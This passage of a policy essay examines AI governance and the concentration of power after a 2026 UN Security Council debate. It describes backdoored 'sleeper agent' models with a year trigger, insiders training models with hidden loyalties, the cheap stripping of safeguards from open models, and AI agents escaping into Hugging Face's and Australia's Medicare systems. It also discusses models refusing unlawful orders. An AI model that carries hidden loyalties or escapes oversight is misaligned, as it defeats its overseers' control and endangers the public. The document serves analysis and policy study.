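The two main risks Amodei described in the chamber were misuse and loss of control, according to Stanciuc. The Associated Press report on ABC News says Altman and Amodei both asked the world to keep the power of AI from being concentrated in one company or country, but it does not quote Amodei on the subject.

Amodei had said much more about this danger in January, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. It describes four tools for seizing power: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and an AI strategist that advises a ruler. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies that lead in AI, then about other undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies come fourth, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to write. These companies own data centres, know best how to use their models, and reach millions of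 people every day.

John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of the American economy in his day. In the essay, Amodei points out that the richest person alive had already passed that share before AI had most of its economic effect.

Amodei's remedies differ from Altman's principle because he wants democracies to stay ahead of China and use AI for defence, as long as they don't turn it on their own citizens. That would leave a few countries with a large advantage over the rest, which he considers safer than the alternatives.

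Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned the Council about relying on companies in July 2023, at its first meeting on AI. He told members that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors", according to *UNSC meeting*, a transcript published by Digital Watch. Only companies then had the computers, data and money to build the strongest systems. Clark wanted governments to learn to test these systems themselves, because otherwise the companies might capture their regulators and a narrow group of private firms would decide the future. In 2025, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi also raised the concentration of power with the Council, according to the United Nations.

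### How a lead in AI could turn into power

#### Replacing people who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, the lawmakers voted against the decree within three hours, and Yoon lifted it after about six. Lee Jae Myung, who later became president and chaired the Council's 2025 debate on AI, had climbed a fence to get in and vote.

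Armed robots under one man's command would have carried out the order, unless someone had designed them to refuse unlawful orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the British research organisation Forethought, starts from the premise that even dictators need people to fight, administer and keep secrets, and that those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A ruler with enough capable AI could do without most of them.

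Companies depend on their staff in a similar way. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google chose not to renew it. Staff protests would put less pressure on a company whose AI wrote its code and ran its servers.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to listen, even if it still held elections. Oil states offer some support for this idea, although Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy.

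#### A lead that feeds on itself

Unlike in most industries, a company that is 20% ahead in AI could automatically get further ahead. This could happen if the models do the research that improves them, because a better model would then improve faster.

Suppose two companies' models improve at a percentage rate proportional to their current ability. The follower starts with an ability of 1 and at first improves at 50% a year, while the leader starts at 1.2 and 60%. A model with starting ability *A* has an ability of *A* / (1 − 0.5*At*) after *t* years.

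| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 year | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 18 months | 12 | 4 | 200% |

If both companies had grown at the same constant rate, the advantage would still be 20%. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, Davidson (2025) applies similar reasoning to whole economies and concludes that a country with a modest lead could come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone.

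The formula also predicts that the leader's ability becomes infinite after 20 months, which is impossible. In practice, progress slows as researchers run short of chips for experiments and use up the easy discoveries. Competitors also catch up by hiring each other's staff and copying each other's methods. So far, this has kept any company from getting far ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still close, and the best open Chinese models are only some months behind them.

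However, a lead of a few months could come to matter more. If AI made research ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would trail by as much progress as now takes 30 months.

#### Withholding the best models

A company that sells access to a model can also stop selling it. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding tools, and Anthropic had an understandable reason not to supply a competitor. But Windsurf's customers, who had done nothing wrong, had to find another way to use Claude or switch to another model.

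Developers can also concentrate power by keeping a model to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that a company could build an enormous advantage with internal models while the public saw only ordinary product releases. Keeping a model private may be the safe choice if criminals could misuse it, but it still gives the company abilities that nobody else has.

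### Who could seize power

**A company's leaders** could set a huge number of copies of their best model to work on hacking, political strategy and persuasion before anyone outside had a comparable system. But companies don't have armies, and a government can send police into a data centre or cut off its electricity. A company would need to stay hidden until it was too strong to stop, or have allies in the state. An open takeover by a company acting alone is therefore the least likely of the three cases, at least while governments still control most weapons.

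A head of state already has legal authority, an army and a police force, and so has less to do to seize full control. Officials could use AI that obeys the leader to replace people who might object. Forethought recommends that governments require military AI to follow the law rather than any one person's wishes, and avoid depending on a single system.

A company can sometimes restrain a government by refusing certain uses of its AI, but the refusal has limited effect if a competitor is willing to replace that company. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and lost its contract as a result. Within about a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement included similar limits, but the public can't easily check how similar they are.

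A few employees at an AI company, or a spy among them, could train a model to serve them secretly while behaving normally for everyone else. If armies and ministries then adopted the model, these insiders could gain influence over those institutions. If the model helped train its successors, it might also pass that hidden loyalty on to them.

Researchers have already built simple models with hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training the models on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach them to hide it better.

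Testers with enough access can sometimes detect a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), four teams investigated a model to which Anthropic's researchers had given a secret aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. The aim was an odd preference about pleasing graders, so the study is weak evidence of how well a skilled insider could hide a political loyalty. It does suggest that testers would need more than a customer's access to find one.

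### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic?

Fear of concentrated power has influenced OpenAI since its early years. In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, their fellow co-founder, that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI. They also questioned why Altman wanted to be chief executive. OpenAI published the emails during its legal fight with Musk, so it had an interest in making him look bad, but their worry was evidently real.

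After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation owned about 26% of the business and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors matters more than its stake. A foundation committee can also stop a release on safety grounds. But after the reorganisation, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so the directors were largely supervising themselves.

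OpenAI's non-profit board had already tried to use its power when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Critics of OpenAI take this as proof that the board had only formal control. Altman's supporters can reply that power was quite widely spread, since hundreds of employees overruled four directors who had explained themselves badly. Either way, the staff decided the outcome because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. If AI did most of their work, a future board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, but a chief executive would also find it easier to ignore the staff.

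Anthropic's structure is different. Its filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, gives new shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.
- The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.
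- The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic can amend it.

All the other shareholders together have 49.9% of the vote on those matters, so they can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but can do so without losing the special vote, so the pledge doesn't reduce the founders' control.

There is a reasonable case for this design. Ordinary shareholders might push Anthropic to release a profitable model too early, and the founders could refuse. The trustees own no stock, which should also make it easier for them to put safety before profit. But the public has to trust the judgement of seven founders and a small group of trustees whom it didn't elect.

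OpenAI and Anthropic have more internal checks than a business with one controlling owner, but all of those checks depend on people inside the company or people it helped select. Neither company gives a vote to the users, workers or foreign governments that a failure would affect.

### Would common standards shut out rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic could gain from the rules they are asking for. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

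Testing costs can exclude rivals even when nobody intends it. If a full set of tests cost $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of that revenue on testing, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half of its revenue.

Europe's privacy law provides some evidence that this happens. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. The sites soon cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15%, and concentration among those suppliers rose by about 17%. Websites tended to drop smaller suppliers and keep Google, even though the law was meant to restrain companies like Google. However, the number of suppliers the sites used recovered within months, and privacy rules are different from safety tests.

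Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust problems. An antitrust lawsuit in the United States names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Open Magazine ran a story about it under the headline "AI Safety or Collusion?" Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. If three companies agreed to delay their models, customers might face higher prices and have no way to tell whether safety was the real reason. A government rule would be easier to defend in court than a private agreement.

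Altman's reply to the Council was that standards should not lock in the companies that already lead and should support developers of both open and closed models. He gave no method for ensuring this. Three choices would probably matter most:

- **Who has to take the tests.** Anthropic's proposed framework has thresholds for revenue, research spending and computing power, so most start-ups would be exempt. A fast-growing challenger would still face the full cost soon after crossing them.
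- **Who pays.** A public laboratory could run the tests free of charge for smaller developers. This would cost taxpayers little compared with what the industry spends on chips.
- **What the standard demands.** A rule that a developer must monitor every user is manageable for a closed model. No developer can do it for an open one, because people run their copies on their own machines. The rule would amount to a ban on open models, even if it never mentioned them.

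OpenAI's September plan avoids the worst form of entrenchment because its standards would not be licences. A start-up could ignore them and still sell its model, but so could a reckless company. Rules strict enough to stop a dangerous developer will also burden a harmless one, and Altman's condition can reduce that burden but not remove it.

His July proposal for an American-led forum does worse by his own standard, because access to the best models would have depended on the leading country's approval.

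### Delangue's case for open models

Delangue told the Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning its unequal distribution. He worried that attackers could have better AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries could have better AI than the rest (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*).

His evidence came from the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. His staff tried to respond using leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then turned to Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Goodtech's *Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie* (2026) presents his speech as a plea for open AI and against proprietary restrictions.

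Delangue added that open tools are much cheaper and better for privacy, since an organisation can run them without sending its data to another company. He also asked for global rules on disclosing incidents, including mandatory sharing of full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. He objected to science-fiction imagery and to describing AI as if it were human, because he thinks fear leads to bad decisions.

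Hugging Face earns its money from a platform for open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in his argument, just as Altman and Amodei have in theirs. The case he described is still good evidence, because an organisation under attack needed help within hours and the most capable models refused to give it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue more broadly for openness. They think policies to keep powerful AI in a few hands increase the concentration of power and leave society dependent on a few points that can fail. They would put more effort into defences that work no matter who has the technology.

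#### Released models can't be recalled

When a company discovers a flaw in a closed model, it can correct the model, restrict it or switch it off. It can't do any of this to copies of an open model that people have downloaded, and removing a copy's safeguards can be cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

Releasing a model openly gives it to both sides of Delangue's asymmetry, attackers as well as defenders. In cybersecurity this may still favour defenders, who can search their own code for weaknesses before anyone else sees it. The risk is greater in biology, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't give everyone else a vaccine at the same time. A sensible policy might therefore allow open release for all but a few abilities.

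Developers may be able to separate these abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model performed normally on other subjects and still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of biological text meant to restore it. However, it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The model was also small, and a stronger one might work out what its developers had left out.

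Closed developers could also address Delangue's complaint by approving hospitals, banks and security teams in advance to use less restricted versions of their models. With that approval, Hugging Face could have used the best models in July. But the companies would still choose whom to approve, and a defender they didn't know would be no better off.

Open weights don't give everyone equal power, because a large model needs expensive chips to run, and a country without them would have to rent computing from the same few cloud companies. OpenAI has released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, while Anthropic has released none, according to TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future*. OpenAI's strongest models are closed. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* contrasts this with Altman's fear of a single company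 controlling AI.

### Which measures would spread power?

| Measure | Effect on who holds power |
|---|---|
| Common model tests | Give governments information but leave control with the companies; could favour large companies if the tests are costly |
| Incident reports | Spread knowledge to governments and victims; leave control with the companies |
| Sharing full agent traces (Delangue) | Spreads knowledge more widely, to defenders and researchers |
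| Agreement against AI-built biological weapons | Mostly leaves power alone; could restrict open models |
| Ways to verify what models can do | Move some power to the governments that do the checking |
| No training without a strong case for human control | Leaves power with the company if it judges its own case; moves it to governments if they judge |
| Licences (Bengio) | Move power to governments |
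| Open models (Delangue) | Spread power to anyone with enough chips, including attackers |

The measures that Altman and Amodei requested mostly spread information. This helps because a government can't restrain a company whose abilities it doesn't know about, though the warning about power seems to call for much more. Stronger oversight would restrain the companies, but a government with authority to stop any model could also use it to reward friends and punish critics. Courts, elected legislatures and several competing developers would have to limit that authority.

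Better human control over AI doesn't by itself stop a few people from using it to concentrate power. An AI system that obeys its operator perfectly is unlikely to escape, but it would be very useful to an operator attempting a coup. A safety case showing that people can control a model should therefore also identify those people and who can stop them.

Common tests could address some of this danger. Testers could check whether a model helps with an unlawful seizure of power when its company's chief executive asks and, if they have access to the model's internals, look for hidden loyalties. Forethought also suggests that companies record how their staff use the strongest models, and that more than one group have access to the same capabilities. None of these measures appears in the published accounts of Altman's and Amodei's requests.

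A model that refuses an unlawful order also creates a problem, because it is then outside its operator's control. Developers would have to define unlawful orders narrowly to avoid training the model to overrule people whenever it disagreed with them. Splitting authority among several people, so that no one person could give such an order, would depend less on the model's judgement.

The same checks would have to apply to governments, since Altman's principle covers countries as well as companies. Existing law mostly doesn't impose such checks on governments. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

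## How have governments answered the requests?

By early December 2026, no international body had gained the power to test frontier models or oversee the companies that build them. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and Russia wants each country to set its own controls. China and France want countries to write common rules through the UN, while Britain is seeking an agreement through the G20, a group of large economies. At least 20 other countries have called for mandatory tests, shared incident reports and possibly a new international institution.

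### The United States

Michael Kratsios did not rule out talks, but he warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He also refused to treat the speed of frontier AI development as a reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026).

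Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, had explained the reasoning in June. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should approach AI as an opportunity, not mainly as something to restrict. He called the American alternative "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country's independence depends on being able to contribute to the next breakthroughs, not on controlling every part of its technology supply. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement along these lines at the same summit.

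A good argument for this position is that a bad global rule could delay new medicines everywhere at once, whereas if one country writes a bad rule, its neighbours can see the damage and choose differently. American companies would also carry most of the burden. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

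The argument is weaker when the harm crosses borders. Australia could not have protected its Medicare portal by writing better rules for Australian companies, because an American company ran the agent.

American policy is compatible with part of what Altman and Amodei requested. Trump's June executive order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, but it makes this voluntary and explicitly rules out compulsory licences. The United States has also agreed to exchange incident warnings with China. Common testing methods that an American agency helped to write would fit this approach, but an international body with authority over American companies would not. *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (Swartz, 2026) describes the two executives as directly at odds with Trump. They are at odds with him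 on government oversight, but less so on shared testing methods.

### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected to exclusive technology blocs. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he told the Council each country has the right to choose AI products based on its needs and the market. He said that forcing countries to take sides slows technical progress and hurts smaller states most.

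Fu also opposed blocs on safety grounds, arguing that they would produce incompatible systems and technical standards. This matters for the request for common tests because if an American-led group and a Chinese-led group each wrote its own tests, a government in Nairobi or Jakarta couldn't compare an American model's score with a Chinese model's.

Besides encouraging open-source development, he proposed:

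- better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's risks
- firm action against terrorists, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI
- restraint in military uses, with people always making the final decision
- more say for developing countries, so that AI doesn't become a game for rich countries and rich people
- coordination of national strategies, rules and technical standards, leading to a global framework with the UN as the main channel

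The first of these is fairly close to the incident reporting that Altman and Amodei requested. But Xinhua's account does not mention independent tests of Chinese models or any way for other countries to check what Chinese companies are doing.

China's position also suits its interests. Chinese developers make the best open models, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November Fu warned the Council against "overstretching the concept of national security" and erecting technological barriers. He probably had those export controls in mind.

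China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Fu described it as the first intergovernmental body for AI and invited more countries to join. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. A small organisation can often settle technical questions faster than the UN's 193 members. But if this one writes standards without American participation, it could add to the fragmentation that Fu warned about.

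### Russia, France and Britain

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI. He said that each country should decide how, and that international dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus, according to 尚 and 谭. Like the United States, Russia wants to keep the important decisions under national control. Requiring consensus would weaken any forum, because a single country could block an agreement. A forum only for governments would also leave out the companies, which know the most about the incidents.

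France gave the broadest answer. Barrot said developers should not increase AI's abilities faster than people learn to understand, assess and control them. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. In his October essay, he calls the Council meeting the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is "irreversible".

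That depends partly on whether regulating AI falls within the Council's role. France's argument about dangerous expertise rests on the Council's long record of dealing with weapons. Barrot's essay adds that models acting outside the limits their designers set are a threat in themselves. The Council accepted a comparable argument in September 2014, when it unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although nobody had caused the outbreak on purpose and no army was involved. This precedent supports France's legal case, since the UN Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat. It is less useful politically because Ebola had already killed more than 2,000 people by then.

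Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, answered the American concern about growth by telling the Council that countries can gain AI's huge benefits only if regulation is in place. He wanted governments to make sure that AI is safe and its developers are transparent, and to guard better against accidents. Whether he is right about growth depends on the rule. A hospital is more likely to buy a model that an independent laboratory has tested, but if the test takes two years, the hospital might have no model to buy in the meantime.

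### The declaration of 21 September

Two days before the Council meeting, Norway and Finland launched a joint declaration, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, and makes three demands:

1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before deployment and evaluation by qualified independent experts who have enough access to assess the risks.
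2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

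The declaration overlaps with much of what Altman and Amodei told the Council.

| Subject | Declaration | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluators | Common standards; a strong case for human control before training | Common standards for testing loss of control and misuse |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Fast, accurate reports, a way to classify them, and secure channels | Notification of incidents that matter to global security |
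| Verification | A possible task for a new institution | Standards that let countries verify compliance | Systems for checking models' abilities and countries' commitments |
| New institution | Explore creating one | None in the chamber; an American-led forum in July | None in the chamber |
| Biological weapons | Not mentioned | No reported request | An agreement not to use AI to build them |
| Help for countries without AI expertise | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation | No reported request | No reported request |

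The biggest difference is that the declaration calls for mandatory tests. Both executives have supported compulsory tests in the United States, but the accounts of their speeches to the Council mention only common standards. The declaration is oddly worded, because it asks the companies to develop the mandatory tests, when only a law can make their competitors take them.

The declaration is also weaker than Altman's speech on timing. Altman wanted developers to make their case before training, while the declaration calls for tests before deployment. That request might not have covered the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack.

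The help for other countries probably reflects what many governments care about most. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, organisers asked participants to rank their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups chose safety. Kenya and South Africa would have been less likely to sign a declaration that offered them only safety rules.

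#### What the new institution might do

The power to call states together is the most original part of the declaration. Suppose countries had agreed on a threshold for AI that does research without human help, and a company reported that its new model had crossed it. The institution would call a meeting where governments could compare evidence and discuss whether to demand stricter safeguards or a halt. The institution would not have to order anything, which should make it easier for governments to accept. But it would depend on someone reporting that the model had crossed the threshold, and the declaration doesn't say who would have to report this.

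Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and one of the leaders who signed, chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the global financial crisis, and its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The board coordinates rules but cannot impose them. It agrees on standards for large banks, leaves national regulators to enforce them, and publishes reviews of how well its members apply them. A similar board for AI would suit the American preference for national authority better than an inspectorate would. But bank regulators already had the power to enforce what the board agreed, and most countries have no equivalent for frontier AI.

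#### Who signed and who didn't

The 21 September version names leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The next day, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the latest published count, 21 countries and the Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so a count of names is one higher than a count of countries. The declaration remains open to other leaders.

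The signatories are:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia, the Middle East and Oceania:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **North America:** Canada

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the declaration, Stanciuc notes. The absence of Britain and France probably means little, since both asked for similar measures in the Council, but the absence of the United States and China limits the declaration far more. If those two countries have 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the signatories share the remaining 10% with every other country that didn't sign. The signatories could all pass the strictest possible laws for their own developers without affecting most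 frontier training.

The signatories' markets give them more influence. A company that wants customers in Germany, Spain or the Netherlands must follow EU law wherever it trains its models. Some signatories also work closely with Washington. In June, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and AI supply chains. They have therefore been able to support international oversight without having to choose between the United States and its critics.

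Only three of the Security Council's 15 members signed the declaration: Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia. None of them has a veto.

### What the Security Council could do next

If Council members wanted to go beyond a briefing, they would have four main options.

| Option | What it could do about AI | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | Recognise loss of control as a threat to peace; ask the Secretary-General for regular reports | Any of the 15 members |
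| Non-binding resolution | Urge countries to test models and share incident reports | A permanent member, or seven members who don't vote in favour |
| Subsidiary body | Collect incident reports and compare national rules | Usually the same as for a resolution |
| Binding resolution | Require every country to make developers test their models and report incidents | The same as for any other resolution |

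A presidential statement is the mildest of these, but it may not be the easiest to get, because all 15 members must accept every word. In September the Council negotiated one on terrorism, a subject its members broadly agree on. Global Issues reported that the talks were tense, partly over wording about new technology.

Members who can't persuade the whole Council can issue their own statements. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. Such a statement shows which countries agree, but it doesn't carry the Council's authority.

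#### Binding measures

The Council has occasionally required every country to change its laws. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and created a committee to follow their progress. In 2004 resolution 1540, also adopted unanimously, imposed similar requirements to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups.

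The Council could act on Amodei's request about biological weapons by building on resolution 1540. It could add that countries must make AI developers test whether their models would help a private group build such a weapon, and restrict any model that would. This would not require a new institution, because the resolution already has a committee with a mandate until 2032. The United States, China and Russia all voted for the original resolution, and all have reason to fear biological terrorism. A similar resolution on AI agents that escape would be harder to pass, because it would mostly impose duties on American companies and, increasingly, Chinese ones.

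Even a successful resolution would face the objection that it is unfair for 15 countries to write law for 193. Fu and many developing countries already complain that they have too little say in AI. An agreement that all UN members negotiated would have more legitimacy, but it would take much longer and bind only the countries that joined.

#### Why the veto matters

The United States could veto binding rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, and China could do the same for its own developers. Under the UN Charter, a country must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute it is party to, but it can still vote on binding enforcement measures.

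The Council might avoid a veto by creating a subsidiary body, since the Charter lists this among procedural matters, to which the veto doesn't apply. In 1959 the Soviet Union voted against a subcommittee to gather information on fighting in Laos, but the Council set it up anyway because its president ruled that the decision was procedural. Supporters of AI rules could try the same with a group that studies incidents, but the two governments with the most information could refuse to share it.

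Using the veto also has political consequences. Under a 2022 resolution, the General Assembly normally holds a debate after a permanent member casts a veto. That member may speak first but doesn't have to justify its vote, and every other country can criticise it in public. The Assembly can also pass its own resolution by majority vote, which no country can veto. The resolution wouldn't be binding, but the Assembly created both the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue this way.

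### The UN after September

On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that AI was changing security faster than institutions could adapt. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also said countries should work towards a shared framework for managing AI's risks, backed by "credible and independent oversight".

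The first part is close to what Altman and Amodei requested. Guterres's calls for independent oversight and for holding the companies themselves accountable go further. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers of those technologies to account. He added that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibility, which puts the burden on the two governments least likely to accept outside oversight.

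Guterres cannot carry this out himself, because he is stepping down after a decade in office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for how the world governs AI. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. A candidate who promised a powerful AI regulator would risk an American veto.

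The Global Dialogue, in which all 193 members took part in July, is the most inclusive place to continue. Its second session will be in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that the Assembly has so far authorised no sessions after that, while the scientific panel has a three-year mandate. Unless members extend the Dialogue, the panel could still be producing evidence after the forum meant to discuss it has closed. The panel's co-chairs also decline to recommend policies because they think recommendations would politicise its findings, so others will have to turn the evidence into proposals.

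### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has chosen a different forum. It takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries had to "draw a line in the sand" and insist that humans always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

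- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The second guardrail matches both executives' request for incident reports, and the fourth reflects Amodei's worry about misuse. The third is closer to Bengio's wish for experts outside the companies to judge their safety claims. None of the four specifies what a government should do if the experts find that a developer is not managing the risks.

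Burnham based his warning on conversations with company leaders and advice from the AI Security Institute, both of which suggested that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman. He asked the institute to publish its letter to him on the growing risks, and he offered its expertise to other countries. That offer may be the most immediately useful part of his plan, because it doesn't depend on an agreement and few governments have a team that can test a frontier model.

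#### The timetable

The United States hosts this year's G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the summit, as a basis for discussion. Three days before Burnham's statement, a Foreign Office minister told a member of parliament that Britain would give full details of its G20 priorities only after Miami, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two statements are consistent if Britain wants to test reactions to the standards before it settles the rest of the plan. Even so, negotiations on the compact would probably last well into 2027, which is slow for a danger that Burnham describes as urgent.

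#### Would the G20 agree?

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and the African Union. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement even without a formal veto. Only five of its 19 member countries signed the September declaration (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye).

The G20 has agreed on AI before. In 2019, during Trump's first term, its leaders endorsed explicitly non-binding principles, based on the OECD's, that called for AI to be safe, transparent and accountable. The leaders' declarations from New Delhi in 2023 and Rio de Janeiro in 2024 also contained agreed wording on AI. This record makes agreement on the general idea of human control quite plausible, especially since China and Russia endorsed some form of it in the Council. The third guardrail will be a better test of Burnham's plan, because it would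 require governments to let independent experts examine their leading companies.

Burnham is also tightening British law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, and would cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It would not cover government services, although the government will propose a review of whether it should. So the bill as it stands would not require a report if an escaped AI agent broke into a British government website, as one did in Australia.

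### What the new US Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. They can't make Trump accept global governance, because the president negotiates with other countries. A treaty also needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

Congress has more power over the companies. Its committees can hold hearings and demand documents and testimony without the president's consent. They could ask OpenAI for the records of its escaped agents, or ask Anthropic how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The European Commission can already demand documents from American companies that offer models in the EU. Many other governments can't, so they would learn a good deal from the published answers.

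Passing a law would be harder. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Trump could veto whatever passed. To override him, Democrats would need many Republican votes in both houses. A bill requiring the independent audits in the September White House accord might have the best chance, because Trump and six leading companies have already endorsed them as a voluntary measure.

An American law could do much of what the executives requested even without an international agreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic would have to follow it wherever their models caused trouble. Congress could, for example, require developers to warn any foreign government whose systems their agents had entered, which would have covered the Medicare breach. But if a federal law replaced the rules of California and New York with weaker ones, as critics of federal pre-emption fear, other countries would have less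 information about American models than they do now.
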